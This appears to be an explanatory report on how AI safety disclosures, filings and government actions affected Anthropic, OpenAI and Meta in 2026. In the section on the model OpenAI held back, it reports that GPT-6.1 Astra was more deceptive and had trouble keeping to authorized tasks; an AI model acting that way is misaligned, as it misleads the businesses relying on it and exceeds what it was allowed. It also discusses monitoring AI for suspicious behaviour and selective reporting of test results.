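Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. If Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year on some measure of ability, the threshold would be a gain of 20 points a year, and a factor of 1.97 would give 19.7. In its separate study of the period up to October, METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A Los Angeles restaurant with 89 points depends on an inspector's judgment to reach an A, whereas Anthropic made the judgment about itself.

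These were the main events before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of two |
| October 26 | Its first stock-market filing warns that it may recognize an acceleration only after it has happened |
| November 2 | An amended filing admits that this has happened before and says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
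| November 5 | METR publishes its two reports |
| November 9 | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | A second amended filing says Anthropic has met the threshold |
| November 19 | The shares start trading |

The last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall pace and future models.

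### What made Anthropic change its statement

Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. In the meantime, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had written that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), and Mowshowitz had backed a journalist's call for Congress to subpoena the company.

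But Anthropic had warned on November 2, before METR published anything, that it might soon meet the threshold. Public reaction to METR's reports cannot explain that warning. METR may still have influenced it, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and so would have needed to see what METR planned to publish. Anthropic may have changed its filing because it expected readers to notice the difference, which would be an anticipatory response.

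Securities law is another strong explanation, because the risk of an investor lawsuit gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to correct anything doubtful before November 19. ABC News reports in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) that the first filing included a warning of "existential risk to humanity." The simplest explanation is that research really had sped up since the summer. All of these causes could have operated at once, and the dates alone don't show which ones did.

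Anthropic's statement changed more clearly than its conduct. The policy's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development, using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems, and doing more ambitious security research. On November 10, however, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Investors did not visibly object, and the stock offering went ahead nine days later.

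### What METR could not publish

Anthropic invited METR in and could refuse its requests, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). From mid-August to late October, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, but did not test the models itself.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, but readers now have to trust METR's judgment, and METR can look again only if Anthropic lets it.

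METR had also criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In a May review, METR said the report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR thought an internal staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access. The criticism may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it another reason to want a credible outside opinion.

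Disclosure sometimes revealed problems that no outsider had raised. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic admitted in the report to an eleven-month gap in one of its automated safeguards, which it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic also revised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to publish these details.

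### Customers who cancelled

The clearest case of customers leaving a developer in 2026 followed a military agreement and was unrelated to any safety report. In late February, the US government broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and an online campaign urged people to cancel ChatGPT.

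TechCrunch reported, using figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day. Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and the company added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI probably lost only a small share of its users despite the 295% rise in uninstalls. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes an app on a given day, a rise of that size brings the number to about four in 1,000. OpenAI was also facing criticism from its own employees and from politicians. Still, it changed a contract within days of a public protest, faster than restaurant owners or carmakers could usually respond.

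News coverage set off the cancellations. People could understand the issue without reading a technical document, they cared about it, and they had another chatbot to switch to. People can rarely understand what a system card discloses without reading the technical document itself. No comparable wave of cancellations seems to have followed a published safety test result.

### Government limits on releases

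Governments have had the most direct effect on which models people can use. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the administration's order says it does not require a license.

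It is unclear whether published test results influenced these decisions. Officials could have used results such as the UK AI Security Institute's finding in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could break into a small, weakly defended test network, which no model had done before. But they may also have relied on confidential briefings, intelligence or their own tests under the unpublished federal framework.

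If officials relied on published results, this would be a complete action cycle with a regulator as the user. The mortgage data similarly worked best when regulators could block a merger. If officials relied on private information, public disclosure may have made no difference. Either way, the companies complied because the government had power over them, which it used without waiting for customers to react.

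### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks, according to a September 28 Reuters article. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

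Users could not have reacted to published test results, because OpenAI had not released the model and so did not have to publish any. The company acted on what it had learned itself. Unlike the factories that added up their emissions only because a law made them, OpenAI already tested its models before the law required it to report the results.

The disclosure rules may still have influenced the decision. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra when it released the model. A manager who expected bad headlines might have preferred to wait, just as water utilities reduced their violations before customers saw the first report. But alignment problems do not always count as catastrophic risks under the law, so OpenAI might not have had to reveal everything it found.

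The delay has at least two other explanations. California was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, which made this a bad time to release a model that strayed from its instructions. Such a model is also a poor product, because businesses do not want an agent that deceives them or does things they have not authorized. OpenAI's customers and the wider public had the same interest in this case, so the decision does not show that the company would delay a model that was dangerous only to outsiders.

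OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This suggests that safety standards affected its schedule, but OpenAI has an interest in appearing careful. A stronger test would compare how often developers delay models before and after disclosure becomes compulsory. For that, researchers would need a record of cancelled and postponed releases, which no law requires developers to keep or publish.

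### Promises that became easier to keep

AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them, whereas a restaurant cannot change what counts as an A. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and said it would handle that risk through other rules.

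Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. TIME reported that the company had dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense to keep such promises alone while competitors raced ahead.

These changes are not necessarily gaming. A safety measure that a company adopts alone may do little good if customers move to a less careful rival, and the first frameworks described risks that nobody yet understood well. Anthropic's new policy dropped a firm promise but also introduced the regular risk reports that METR later criticized. Still, a looser promise is easier to keep and gives outsiders less basis for holding the company to its word.

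Mowshowitz expects developers to go further. In a commentary on the August report, he predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. Anthropic did not do this in November, when it declared that it had met its research threshold. But that declaration did not oblige it to stop or slow down, so it burdened the company less than it would have under the earlier promise.

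Developers can also choose which results to publish. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a public ranking where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one it released. Meta said it routinely experimented with different versions, but LMArena said Meta's conduct was not what it expected of developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4.

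Testing many versions of a model can raise theَ published score even if none of them is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions get scores that vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points above the average. A company that publishes only that score will seem to have made a large improvement.

LMArena measures which answers people prefer, not how safe a model is. But SB 53 lets developers choose their own safety tests, so a developer could similarly report only its most favorable results without stating anything false. Requiring developers to report every version and test they tried would make this harder, though it would also make system cards longer.
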